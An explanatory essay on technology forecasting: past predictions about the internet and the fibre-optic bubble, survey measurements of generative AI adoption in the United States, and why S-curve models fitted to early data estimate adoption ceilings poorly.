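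By 2002 only 2.7 per cent of the country's installed fibre was in use, according to the research firm Telegeography. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65 per cent in each of the previous two years, and most long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy protection. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), a blog post that draws on *The Economist*, gives Odlyzko's estimate that companies wasted $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. Mark Bruneau, a Boston consultant, calculated that American companies spent at least $70 billion more from 1997 to 2002 than demand justified, according to Mondaq's *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake*.

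It is uncertain how much of this the claim caused. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) blamed easy money and deregulation as well as ambitious forecasts. Kevin Werbach, a former official of the Federal Communications Commission, compared blaming the claim to blaming "the guy who fired the starting pistol" for the deaths of sprinters, since nobody had forced companies to build so many duplicate networks. But the claim gave lenders and investors a reason to finance all of them at once.

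Many of the builders also believed that new capacity creates its own demand. Jack Grubman, a prominent telecommunications analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, wrote in 1998 that bandwidth would fill up like an attic. Daily records from JANET, the British academic network, show that traffic rose by less than a third when it doubled its transatlantic capacity that May, although its announcement that users were already filling most of the capacity on some afternoons seemed to support Grubman's view. Even the sceptic Clifford Stoll shared Grubman's assumption. In Elon University's collection of predictions from the early 1990s, he compares the internet to a road system on which every new lane fills with traffic.

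The crash barely affected internet use. Odlyzko estimated backbone traffic at 80,000 to 140,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2002, about four times as much as two years earlier. The Nasdaq share index, which included many new internet companies, had meanwhile lost more than three-quarters of its value.

### Forecasts of how far the internet would spread

Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, a system for connecting computers in an office, wrote in *InfoWorld* in December 1995 that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". One of his reasons was a shortage of capacity, and he was right about the strain. Manufacturers could not supply equipment that was fast enough, and America Online's service failed for 19 hours in August 1996. But providers added capacity, users put up with delays, and the internet did not collapse. In 1997 Metcalfe publicly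 conceded that he had been wrong.

In June 1998, the economist Paul Krugman predicted in the magazine *Red Herring* that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" because "most people have nothing to say to each other". He was attacking Metcalfe's law, the idea that a network's value rises with the square of its number of users. He was right that most pairs of users never contact one another, but people also went online to read, shop and download files. The share of American households online rose from 26 per cent in the survey closest to his article to more than half by September 2001.

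Some optimists were also wrong. Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, thought a billion people might be online by 2000. The Commerce Department suggested 2005 instead, because much of the developing world lacked basic telephone networks. The International Telecommunication Union later estimated that there were about 400 million users in 2000 and just over a billion in 2005. The department's predictions about how people would connect were less accurate. It expected that many Americans would soon go online through their televisions and that several hundred satellites would provide fast connections worldwide by 2002.

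The same report popularised the still-repeated comparison that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13, the personal computer 16 and the internet four. Its endnotes show that the television figure counts Americans while the internet figure counts users worldwide, and that the department measured the internet's growth from 1993. The internet spread fast, but the comparison overstates its lead by drawing its users from a much larger population.

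Coffman and Odlyzko made the most accurate forecast in this group. In 1998 they extrapolated annual doubling and predicted that data would overtake voice on American long-distance networks around 2002. Voice traffic was about 53,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 and growing by less than 10 per cent a year, and their later estimates imply that internet traffic passed it in late 2001 or 2002.

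### Forecasts of profits

Grubman told investors in April 1998 that shares in bandwidth companies were "good values at any price". Level 3, which he was recommending at the time, had lost more than 95 per cent of its market value by 2002. He was right that demand would grow vigorously, but even faster growth would not have made him right about profits unless demand had also outgrown supply. The collapse in bandwidth prices ruined carriers but benefited their customers.

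Forecasts of sales were more accurate. In 1997 the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that American online retailing could reach $115 billion in five to eight years. The Census Bureau later counted about $90 billion in 2005, the end of that period, and sales passed $115 billion a year or two later. An investor could have predicted the size of the market almost correctly and still lost most of a portfolio by buying the wrong companies at 1999 prices.

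### Forecasts of economic and social effects

Krugman predicted in 1998 that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". He later said he had been trying to be provocative and had got it wrong. The fax was a reasonable comparison at the time, because it had spread quickly through network effects but had changed the economy very little. But a fax machine does one job, whereas anyone could invent a new service for the internet without permission from those who ran it.

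Economists had little evidence for either side at the time. The Commerce Department admitted that government statistics showed few productivity gains from information technology outside the industries that made it. *The Internet and the Economic Boom in the United States*, an article by the economist Jeffrey Sachs, nevertheless asserted that the internet pervaded "every area of business life". It cited the rise in business addresses from 27,000 in January 1995 to 764,000 by mid-1997. Those addresses were cheap, and most early ones led only to brochures and contact details. Online sales were still under 1 per cent of American retailing.

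Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades, mocked the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers, order airline tickets or reserve restaurant tables online in his *Newsweek* article "The Internet? Bah!" of 27 February 1995. In 1997, Amazon sold $148 million of books, and travellers were already buying airline tickets online in large numbers. Stoll was wrong about what people would be willing to do, although most shopping stayed in shops for several years.

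Stoll made bolder predictions in his book *Silicon Snake Oil*, published the same year. The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) quotes him as saying that video on demand "will remain a dream", that telephones would not merge with computers and that corner video stores would survive. He also recommended the fax over email because more people could receive one, which was sound advice in 1995 but would not have been in 2005. Stoll judged the internet by its slow connections, unpleasant screens and small number of users at the time, all of which were improving.

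The excerpt from Stoll's article in the Elon University collection also lists what enthusiasts promised: telecommuting, interactive libraries, multimedia classrooms, electronic town meetings, virtual communities, a shift of commerce from malls to networks, and more democratic government. Virtual communities and online commerce arrived within a few years. Working from home remained a minority practice until the 2020 pandemic, although the technology had long been good enough for many office jobs. People still dispute whether the internet has made government more democratic.

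Stoll was most perceptive about how people would behave. He compared online discussion to citizens' band radio, with its "anonymous threats", and wrote that "when most everyone shouts, few listen". His defenders read this as a description of social media, which did not yet exist. He could see it because Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion boards, already worked that way in 1995. He had no such precedent for privacy, and expected obscurity and the high cost of gathering information to keep protecting people. Computers soon made that information cheap to collect.

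## What do adoption data on generative AI show?

The US government first asked households about the internet in October 1997, two and a half years after it opened to commercial traffic. Economists began measuring generative AI use sooner. In August and November 2024, within two years of ChatGPT's launch, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed more than 10,000 Americans. They copied their questions from the government's 1984 survey of computer use so that they could compare generative AI directly with computers. The *New York Times*, the Congressional Budget Office and a governor of the Federal Reserve have mentioned their work, according to the page where they post drafts of the paper.

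### Questions copied from 1984

In October 1984 the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind official US employment figures, asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. Bick and colleagues asked a similar question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and a second about use outside work. They counted anyone who answered yes to either as a user. Respondents first read a short definition of generative AI that named ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, because some people might know the products but not the term.

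The questions were part of the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that is modeled on the government's employment survey and has run since 2020. The survey company Qualtrics collected 5,014 responses in August and 5,329 in November from a panel of about 15 million paid respondents. The panel is not a random sample, so Qualtrics sent invitations in proportions that matched the population by age, sex, education, income and region. It dropped people who rushed or would not promise to answer thoughtfully. Bick and colleagues then weighted the answers by raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats the process until the sample matches official figures on all of them.

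People who answer online surveys for money may be more comfortable with new software than others of the same age and income, and weighting cannot correct for this if nobody measured it. To check, Bick and colleagues compared their results with those of the Pew Research Center, which recruits by postal address and includes people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27 per cent of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, and Bick and colleagues found 29 per cent using it six to nine months later. The match is reassuring, but it covers only one product. They also asked a different online panel the same questions in December 2024 and found that 40.7 per cent used generative AI, against 39.6 per cent in their own survey. The result therefore did not depend on one survey company, though it could still depend on the wording of the questions.

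### Three technologies on a common clock

Bick and colleagues counted the years since each technology reached the mass market, using 1981 for the computer, 1995 for the internet and 2022 for generative AI. The figures in the table come from the February 2025 version of their working paper, which combines the August and November surveys.

| | Generative AI after 2 years | Computer after 3 years | Internet after 2 years |
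|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who used it for their job | 27% | 25% | no data |
| People who used it outside work | 34% | 5% | no data |
| People who used it for either | 39.6% | about 20% | about 20% |

The computer column starts at three years because the government did not ask about computers before 1984. Generative AI was slightly more common at work after two years than the computer was after three. Outside work, it was nearly seven times as common, which accounts for almost all of its overall lead.

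The same kinds of worker were the first to take up generative AI and computers, except that the gap between men and women reversed. About 40 per cent of workers with a degree used generative AI for their job, roughly twice the rate among those without one, and the ratio for computers in 1984 was almost identical. In 1984, 30 per cent of working women used computers, compared with 22 per cent of men, because secretaries were among the first to get them. In 2024, 29 per cent of working men used generative AI, compared with 24 per cent of women.

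The internet figures cover people of all ages, while the AI survey covered only people aged 18 to 64. Children and older people were probably less likely to be online in 1997, but this cannot explain the whole gap. Americans aged 18 to 64 made up about three-fifths of the population at the time. Even if all internet users had been in that age group, the fifth of the population that was online would have been only about a third of the group, still below the AI survey's 39.6 per cent.

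### Why 39 per cent became 45 per cent

Bick and colleagues revised their figure for late 2024 before they changed their conclusion. Their June 2025 draft still gave nearly 40 per cent. In the October 2025 revision they raised the figure to 45 per cent but still wrote that generative AI had spread through workplaces "as fast as" the personal computer. They changed the wording to "faster than" in the version that *Management Science* published in January 2026, which also gave 45 per cent.

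The abstracts don't explain the new numbers, but the questionnaire may. In 2024, respondents read a definition of generative AI and then had to say whether they had heard of it before the survey. The 25.5 per cent who said no skipped the remaining questions and so could not count as users, though some of them may well have used a chatbot without knowing the term. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same set of questions, but with respondents going straight from the definition to the questions about use.

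If correcting for this filter raised the total by six points, just under a quarter of the people who had skipped the questions must have been users, which is plausible. The changes in how often people used generative AI also fit this explanation. The share of workers who used it every workday rose from 9 to 10 per cent, while the share who used it on some days rose from 14 to 17 per cent. Most of the added users were therefore occasional ones, who are the most likely not to know the term. The explanation remains an inference, since Bick and colleagues could have changed other things, such as the weights.

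The change of wording from "as fast as" to "faster than" is easier to explain. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, gives the survey's revised figure for use at work as 40.7 per cent in November 2025, up 9.7 points in a year, which implies 31 per cent in November 2024. The computer had reached 25 per cent after three years, so 31 per cent for generative AI after two years is a clear lead, whereas the earlier figure of 27 per cent was close to a tie.

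Both versions are still cited. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, for instance, quotes 39.6 per cent. The two versions' figures differ by six points, or about seven months of adoption at the pace of growth since.

### The record up to late 2026

Bick, Blandin and Deming's revised quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, shows the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose.

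| Survey | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% |
| November 2024 | 46.3% |
| February 2025 | 48.0% |
| May 2025 | 51.9% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% |

Use grew by about ten percentage points a year throughout. Changes from one quarter to the next are less informative because, with about 5,000 respondents in each survey, chance alone can shift the difference between two consecutive results by about two points in either direction. Four of the seven quarterly changes were smaller than that.

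By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their job and 55 per cent of adults used it outside work. On the common clock, the internet took seven years to reach 60 per cent of Americans, while generative AI passed that level among working-age adults in three and a half years.

Nearly 90 per cent of generative AI users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Adoption Monitor, which brings together several surveys. Daily users are therefore about 15 per cent of working-age adults. Among people who use it for work, Bick and colleagues found that average weekly hours of use stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026. Early adopters may still have increased their use, if people who started later used it less and lowered the average.

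Bick and colleagues call the adoption of generative AI among workers "widespread but shallow". The share of workers who use it exceeds 20 per cent in four out of five occupations, but exceeds 70 per cent in only one out of six. It ranges from 87 per cent of computer and information research scientists to 5 per cent of animal caretakers. Among work tasks, the highest rate is 61 per cent, for reading documents for technical information.

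Other surveys of workers give different results. Gallup polled 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI at work, up from 21 per cent in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Thirteen per cent used it daily. But a survey by the economist Jonathan Hartley and colleagues recently recorded a fall in use at work, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

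A fall in one survey is weak evidence that workers are giving up on AI. Bick and colleagues' own survey recorded an early fall in use at work, from 28 per cent in August 2024 to about 25 per cent in November, but use then rose by almost ten points over the following year. The August figure comes from NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), and the November figure is inferred from the two surveys' combined result of 26.5 per cent. Gallup's very large sample also makes a false rise unlikely. Hartley's result would matter more if later surveys repeated it.

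### Why workers, firms and user counts give different numbers

Estimates of American AI use at work in late 2025 ranged from 18 to 78 per cent. Allen's note compares Bick and colleagues' survey of individuals, the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, and a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of 1,032 executives. The Washington Times (2026) reports a fourth figure, from the Federal Reserve's annual survey of households.

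| Respondents | Question | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses (Census Bureau) | Did the business use AI in any function in the last two weeks? | December 2025 | 18% of firms |
| Workers (Federal Reserve household survey) | Generative AI on the job | October 2025 | 25% of workers |
| Workers (Bick and colleagues) | Generative AI for the job | November 2025 | 41% of workers |
| Executives (Atlanta Fed) | Text generation with large language models | November 2025 | 54%, weighted by employees |
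| Executives (Atlanta Fed) | Any of seven AI technologies, including robotics | November 2025 | 78%, weighted by employees |

Much of the variation in estimates of AI adoption comes from how surveys weight firms. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally. The Atlanta Fed weights each firm by its number of employees, so its figure approximates the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI. Large firms use AI more, and the 5 per cent of American firms with 50 or more employees employ nearly three-quarters of workers.

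Weighting firms by their number of employees could explain the whole gap between 18 and 78 per cent only in an extreme case. If every firm with at least 50 employees used AI, about 14 per cent of smaller firms would also have to use it for the Census figure to be 18 per cent. About 77 per cent of workers would then be employed by a firm that used AI. Firms with at least 50 employees have probably not all adopted AI, so differences in the questions and respondents probably also contribute to the gap.

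The Census Bureau's estimate of how many firms use AI rose sharply when it changed the wording of its survey question. Until November 2025 it asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", so those that used it only for marketing or accounts could reasonably say no. Reported use had risen by 3.9 points, or 68 per cent, in the year to September 2025, which implies a level of about 9.6 per cent. After the Bureau began asking whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions", the figure was 18 per cent by the end of the year. Some of that increase was real growth, but use had been growing by only about four points a year, too slowly to explain a rise of eight points in three months. Manufacturers' reported use more than doubled when the question changed.

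European surveys also show that few firms use AI for production. In 2025 the share ranged from 1 per cent in Serbia to 9 per cent in Sweden, according to *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026).

Respondents also differ in what they know about AI use at their firm. Early workplace surveys found that many workers had opened ChatGPT accounts without telling anyone. About a tenth of those who answer the Census Bureau's questions for their firm say they do not know whether it uses AI. Senior executives should know more about company policy, but Allen suggests they may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Allen doubts that employees' hidden use still explains much, because executives already report such high rates.

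The gap between the two surveys of workers is harder to explain. Both asked about generative AI on the job, only a month apart, yet one result was 16 percentage points higher, far more than a month's growth could account for. If paid survey-takers are unusually keen on new software, the higher figure is too high, even though that survey agrees with Pew on ChatGPT. The lower figure could be too low if the question's wording led people to leave out occasional use. Until someone asks both samples the same question, a range of a quarter to two-fifths describes use at work in late 2025 better than either figure alone.

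Adoption data from one group of workers can mislead about others. For *Firm Data on AI*, the economist Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in seven countries between May and July 2026. Executives in South Africa and Mexico reported the lowest adoption, and those in the United States the highest. But among public employees, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) found the highest use in South Africa, at 84 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in the United States, 65 per cent in the European Union and 55 per cent in Britain. Both findings can be correct, because the public employees who answer a survey may have little in common with workers at a typical private firm.

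Workers and firms tend to agree about where AI is common. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares the share of European workers who said they used AI with the share of enterprises that reported using it, and finds a correlation of 0.86 across 303 combinations of industry and country. Surveys are therefore better at ranking industries and countries than at measuring the level of use in any of them.

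OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide in December 2024. Company counts like this one are based on recorded activity, so they do not depend on people's memory or on whether they know what "generative AI" means. But a user count alone cannot give the share of a population that uses generative AI, because it can include a person with two accounts twice, it leaves out people who use only a rival product, and the company has no data on people who use no AI at all.

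Records of conversations have similar limits. The Harvard Gazette (2025) describes a study of ChatGPT's consumer accounts in which messages were split evenly between work and personal use in June 2024, but nearly three-quarters were personal a year later. Use at work could still have been rising, as surveys showed, because personal messages could have grown faster than work messages and the study left out accounts that employers provided.

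Software that sorts conversations by task can also misclassify what people are doing. OpenAI's researchers classed 15 per cent of ChatGPT use as editing written material, a task that official job descriptions assign to occupations employing only 2.4 per cent of workers. When a lawyer asks for help drafting a contract, software that processes the text without information about the person's job may record the task as editing. Bick and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.11 between the task shares in their survey and those in OpenAI's data.

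### Testing the comparison with earlier technologies

In 1984 most people who used a computer at work did so because their employer had bought one, so the 25 per cent figure largely reflects firms' spending decisions. Many workers who used generative AI in 2024 needed only a free account on an existing computer, so neither they nor their employers had made a comparable commitment. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, head of the cloud storage company Box, who in the early 2010s saw employees sign up for his product in a web browser without involving their IT departments. Similar rates of use at work are therefore stronger evidence that people valued the computer than that they value generative AI.

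Data on who pays would make the comparison fairer. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a monthly poll that began in October 2026, asks workers to say who paid for the AI services they use in their job. Participants come from a panel recruited by postal address, and the list of services includes a fictitious one to catch inattentive respondents. A few years of such data would show how much use continues when somebody has to pay.

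The choice of starting date matters less for generative AI than for the computer. Generative AI could be dated from 2020, when OpenAI gave software developers access to its language model GPT-3. It then took four years to reach 31 per cent of workers, which is about as fast as the computer's three years to 25 per cent. But GPT-3 was a product for specialists and enthusiasts, as the first personal computers were. The comparable starting date for the computer is therefore 1977 at the latest, which means it took at least seven years to reach 25 per cent. Generative AI looks slower only if the two starting dates are chosen by different rules.

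Because people can overlook AI built into other tools, Bick and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound. Their survey does capture some of this use, since 14 per cent of respondents in 2024 said they used products such as Microsoft Copilot that are built into other software. The 1984 question was stricter because it asked only about direct use, so a manager whose secretary typed letters on a word processor should have answered no. Bick and colleagues followed a later version of the question that dropped the word "directly", which may have slightly raised the count of AI users.

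People who stop using generative AI are the hardest group to measure. The survey asks about current use, so someone who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and gave it up should answer no and be counted with people who never used it. Some lapsed users probably still answer yes. In 2024, about one in seven people who said they used generative AI for work had not done so in the previous week. The proportion was the same in November 2025, by Allen's figures, even though the number of users had grown by almost a third. If many people were stopping but still calling themselves users, that proportion should have risen.

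Surveys of generative AI adoption give only the net result of people starting and stopping, so they do not show how many people quit altogether. A rise of 10 points in a year could mean that 10 in every 100 adults started and nobody stopped, or that 20 started and 10 stopped. To tell these apart, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly. The difference matters more for a free service than it did for the computer, because a household that had paid for a machine had a reason to keep using it.

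## Can an early adoption curve show how far a technology will spread?

Surveys and sales records show how many people use a technology now, but investors and governments usually want to know where its growth will stop. The usual method is to fit an S-shaped curve to the first years of data and read off its ceiling. These curves often fit very well once a technology has finished spreading, but the equation behind them makes them much less reliable in its first years.

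### The logistic curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic. It assumes that existing users bring in new ones, and that this gets harder as the supply of possible users runs out. If y is penetration, L the ceiling and k the initial growth rate, then penetration rises at the speed

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

The final y represents existing users. The bracket is the fraction of eventual users who have not yet adopted, so it falls from near 1 toward 0 as penetration approaches the ceiling. While the bracket is near 1, the equation is almost exactly y′ = ky, which is exponential growth and does not contain L.

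Dividing both sides by (1 − y/L)y and integrating gives ln(y/(L − y)) = kt + a constant. In other words, the ratio of people who have adopted to people who have yet to do so grows exponentially. Solving for y, with y₀ as the starting penetration, gives the curve itself:

y(t) = L / (1 + ((L − y₀)/y₀) e^(−kt))

A logistic curve grows fastest at its inflection point, where adoption is half its ceiling (y = L/2). If forecasters knew that adoption was following a logistic curve and had just passed the inflection point, they could find the ceiling by doubling the adoption level at that point.

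Before then, the data contain little information about L. Dividing the original equation by y gives y′/y = k − (k/L)y, so a graph of proportional growth against penetration is a straight line that falls from k to zero at L. Early data all lie near the left end of this line. They give a good estimate of k, but to find L a forecaster has to estimate the slope from closely bunched points and then extend the line a long way.

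### Two ceilings with the same beginning

Suppose a technology starts at 0.5 per cent penetration and k is 1 a year, so it grows about 2.7-fold in the first year. The table shows its penetration with a ceiling of 20 per cent, a ceiling of 80 per cent and no ceiling.

| Years after start | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 80% | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
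| 2 | 3.2% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 20.4% | 27.3% |
| 6 | 18.2% | 57.4% | over 100% |

After two years, penetration differs by 0.4 percentage points between two technologies whose ceilings differ fourfold. A survey of 5,000 people, about the size of each of Bick and colleagues' surveys of generative AI, has a margin of error of about half a point at this level, which is too large to distinguish the two technologies reliably. The gap would be large enough to detect by the fourth year, but the technology with the lower ceiling would already have passed its inflection point.

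The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, k, from the same data. A curve with a 20 per cent ceiling and a growth rate of 1.07 differs by only 0.04 percentage points after one year from a curve with an 80 per cent ceiling and a growth rate of 1. Both reach 3.6 per cent after two years, but after six years the first is at 19 per cent and the second at 57 per cent.

This example assumes a logistic curve, but the adoption of a real technology need not follow one. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that without this assumption even perfect data may not be enough to determine the ceiling. They replaced the bracketed term in the logistic equation with one that stays at exactly 1 until penetration reaches half the ceiling, then falls. With this change, curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the one with the lowest ceiling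 reaches half of it, so even infinitely many error-free measurements before that point could not distinguish them.

Differences between people can have a similar effect. Sandberg and colleagues simulated epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Two of the simulated epidemics, with quite different settings, followed the same path for 18 days and then diverged sharply. New technologies may spread in the same way, because enthusiasts adopt first and their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of people who wait.

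### The Bass model

With no users at all, the logistic equation gives no growth, so it cannot explain how adoption begins. The marketing scholar Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, developed a model that can start from zero. If Y is the number of people who have bought a product and m the number who eventually will, new purchases arrive at the rate

Y′ = (p + qY/m)(m − Y)

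The second bracket is the number of people who have not yet bought, and the first is the rate at which each of them buys. The innovation coefficient, p, covers people who buy regardless of how many others have, for example because they saw an advertisement. The imitation coefficient, q, covers the influence of earlier buyers, which grows with their share of the market. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic with k equal to q.

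Libai, Muller and Peres (2009), in *The Diffusion of Services*, fitted the model to American mobile phone subscriptions from 1984 to 2004 and obtained a p of 0.003 and a q of 0.364. These figures imply that non-subscribers were signing up at 0.3 per cent a year at launch, and at 18.5 per cent a year (0.3 plus half of 36.4) once half the eventual market had subscribed. In this case p started the process, and q accounted for nearly all the growth that followed.

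Bass's model gave good predictions of the size and timing of peak sales when he tested it on historical data for eleven consumer durables. That record made it popular, but a good fit does not prove that buyers imitate one another. Peres, Muller and Mahajan note in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* (2010) that any process that makes people more likely to buy as the number of earlier buyers rises, including competition for status and network effects, will fit the equation. Other researchers think that differences between buyers matter more than influence. If a product's price falls steadily and incomes vary in the usual way, sales will follow an S-curve even if no buyer influences another.

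The Bass model treats m, the number of people who will eventually buy, as fixed. But if affordability drives adoption, a further fall in price can raise m, so a forecaster needs to know which explanation is right.

### Estimates that shift as data arrive

If a curve fitted to early data found the true ceiling on adoption, adding later years would not change the estimate much. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) examined how estimates for twelve innovations changed as they added later observations. On average, when observed penetration rose by 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 per cent. If that relationship held, the estimate would grow by about 43 per cent as penetration doubled. Van den Bulte and Lilien also point out that estimated ceilings in such studies are often close to the number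 of adopters in the last period of data, which amounts to a forecast that growth is about to stop.

Van den Bulte and Lilien then repeated the exercise with data simulated from the Bass model itself, so that the curve was certain to have the right shape. The estimates still shifted by about as much, which they attribute to the data containing too little information for the number of quantities the model has to estimate. In conditions typical of marketing, the model could underestimate the ceiling by 20 per cent and overestimate the imitation coefficient by 30 per cent.

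The bias can exceed 20 per cent. It depended on how noisy the data were, how few points there were and how far the last observation fell below the true ceiling. A forecaster with three years of survey results will probably face all three problems at once.

Early estimates can also be too high. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, measured how skewed adoption curves were relative to the Bass curve, again using twelve real data sets as well as simulations. As more data arrived, the estimated ceiling rose for left-skewed data, as Van den Bulte and Lilien had found, but fell for right-skewed data. A forecaster therefore cannot add a fifth to every early estimate, and the direction of the skew is hard to judge from the first few points.

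A more flexible curve does not solve the problem. Bemmaor and Lee tried one that allows for differences between buyers. On real data, it forecast better than the Bass model one period ahead, but its accuracy fell faster at two and three periods ahead. Van den Bulte and Lilien likewise found that adding parameters made the estimates shift more.

S-curves do not always beat simpler methods either. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David et al., 2022) compared S-curves with ARIMA for forecasting the number of scientific papers on different technologies. ARIMA is a standard method that projects a series from its own past values and assumes no ceiling. The errors were similar for most technologies, but for a minority of emerging ones the S-curve's error was about a hundred times larger. The S-curves therefore failed where early forecasts would have been most useful, although the data measure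 research activity rather than adoption.

### Solar panels and a ceiling that moved

A ceiling can also change after a curve has flattened. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet, 2026) analyzes a register of solar installations in Catalonia that supply their owners with electricity. The first wave of growth ended in September 2015 with 41 installations. A logistic curve fits that wave closely and puts the ceiling at 41.8, with a standard error of 0.4.

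New installations then stopped for about nine months amid a public debate over a tax on self-generated power, although household systems were exempt. Growth resumed in June 2016, and by May 2024 the register listed 102,858 household installations. The logistic curve for this second wave has a ceiling of 118,600. The first curve fitted the first wave accurately but failed as a forecast of solar power in Catalonia. Its margin of error covered only the scatter of the points around the curve, not the possibility that circumstances would change.

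Callau-Boix and colleagues also tested how early they could have found the second ceiling, by removing the most recent months of data and fitting the curve again. The estimates settled only after the peak in monthly installations, which the fitted curve places in January 2023. Earlier estimates tended to be too high, the opposite of the bias that Van den Bulte and Lilien found. Callau-Boix and colleagues suggest that their choice of curve or fitting method may explain the difference. By the end of their data, households had already made 87 per cent of the installations that the curve predicts, so little was left to forecast.

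Even 118,600 may not be the final figure. It equals only about 12 per cent of Catalonia's residential buildings, and few of the systems are on blocks of flats, where neighbours have to agree to share a roof. Simpler rules for shared systems could start a third wave. The peak also came while the Catalan government was paying subsidies and soon after electricity had been unusually expensive.

Forecasters have also underestimated how far a technology would spread in whole countries. Bunea, Della Posta and colleagues (2019), in *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?*, revisit a study that used data up to 2006 and concluded that the solar markets of Japan, the Netherlands and Britain were already mature. All three then grew dramatically, and when the 2019 paper was written, more than 95 per cent of the world's solar capacity dated from after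 2007. Bunea and colleagues attribute much of the later growth to government incentives, so they do not regard it as a failure of the Bass model, but a forecast based on the model in 2006 would still have been badly wrong.

### The transistor extrapolated from 1955

The transistor's early sales show how much a long-range forecast depends on the ceiling the forecaster chooses. In the figures Dukat published, sales rose from 1.32 million in 1954 to 3.65 million in 1955, a 2.77-fold increase. Someone forecasting 1966 sales in early 1956 could have fitted a logistic curve with any ceiling above 3.65 million a year exactly to both figures, because two figures cannot determine a curve with three unknowns.

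One option is to ignore the ceiling and multiply 3.65 million by 2.77 eleven times, which gives about 270 billion transistors in 1966. Another is to take the ceiling from the older technology, using Dukat's figure of 250 million tubes a year for new entertainment equipment. A logistic curve that levels off at 250 million has a growth rate of 1.03 a year.

| Year | Constant growth (million) | Logistic with ceiling of 250 million (million) | Actual sales (million) |
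|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 28 | 26 | 28.7 |
| 1960 | 590 | 179 | 127.9 |
| 1963 | 12,600 | 246 | 300.0 |
| 1966 | 267,000 | 250 | about 850 |

The 1966 figure of 850 million comes from Invention & Technology's *Transistor* (2010), which does not give its source, but it is consistent with the industry's other figures. Sales grew by about 42 per cent a year from 1963 to 1965, when they reached 608 million, and 850 million would mean growth of 40 per cent in 1966.

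Both methods' forecasts for 1957 were nearly right, so checking them after two years would have given no reason to prefer either. By 1966, the constant-growth forecast was too high by a factor of about 300, while the logistic forecast, even with a poorly chosen ceiling, was too low by a factor of only 3.4.

Dukat's article also contained a clue that 250 million was too low. He wrote that transistors would be useful where tubes had never been able to compete with mechanical devices, such as in a fully automatic telephone switchboard. The number of tubes in radios and televisions could not include such uses, so a careful reader would have treated it as a minimum.

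No single logistic curve could have fitted transistor sales over the whole period, because proportional growth in a logistic curve can only slow down. Sales grew by 33 per cent a year from 1960 to 1963 and then by 42 per cent a year to 1965, as new buyers adopted cheap silicon transistors. Annual sales also differ from penetration, because the same manufacturers buy transistors every year and can put more of them in each product.

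Even the growth rate was uncertain. Dukat thought sales in 1953 had probably been somewhat under one million. If they were one million, sales grew on average 1.9-fold a year from 1953 to 1955. Constant growth at that rate gives 4.5 billion in 1966, so one extra year of data cuts the forecast from 270 billion to 4.5 billion.

The experts whom *Time* consulted in 1958 did much better by ignoring the trend. *Time* reported that semiconductor sales had risen from $15 million in 1954 to an estimated $195 million in 1958. At the same growth rate, they would have reached about $63 billion in 1967. The experts forecast about $1 billion, which simple extrapolation could not have produced, so they must have relied on their knowledge of the industry.

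### Finding a ceiling outside the curve

Sandberg and colleagues trust a ceiling most when it comes from independent evidence. For example, a disease cannot infect more people than there are, and the share of people who use a technology cannot exceed 100 per cent. About 62 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI in May 2026, so that limit already removes most of the uncertainty about how many people will use it, though not about how much they will use it. The 100 per cent limit applies only when adoption is measured as the share of people who use a technology. Peres and colleagues report that mobile phone penetration had passed 100 per cent in several developed countries by the end of the 2000s, because many people had more than one phone or number.

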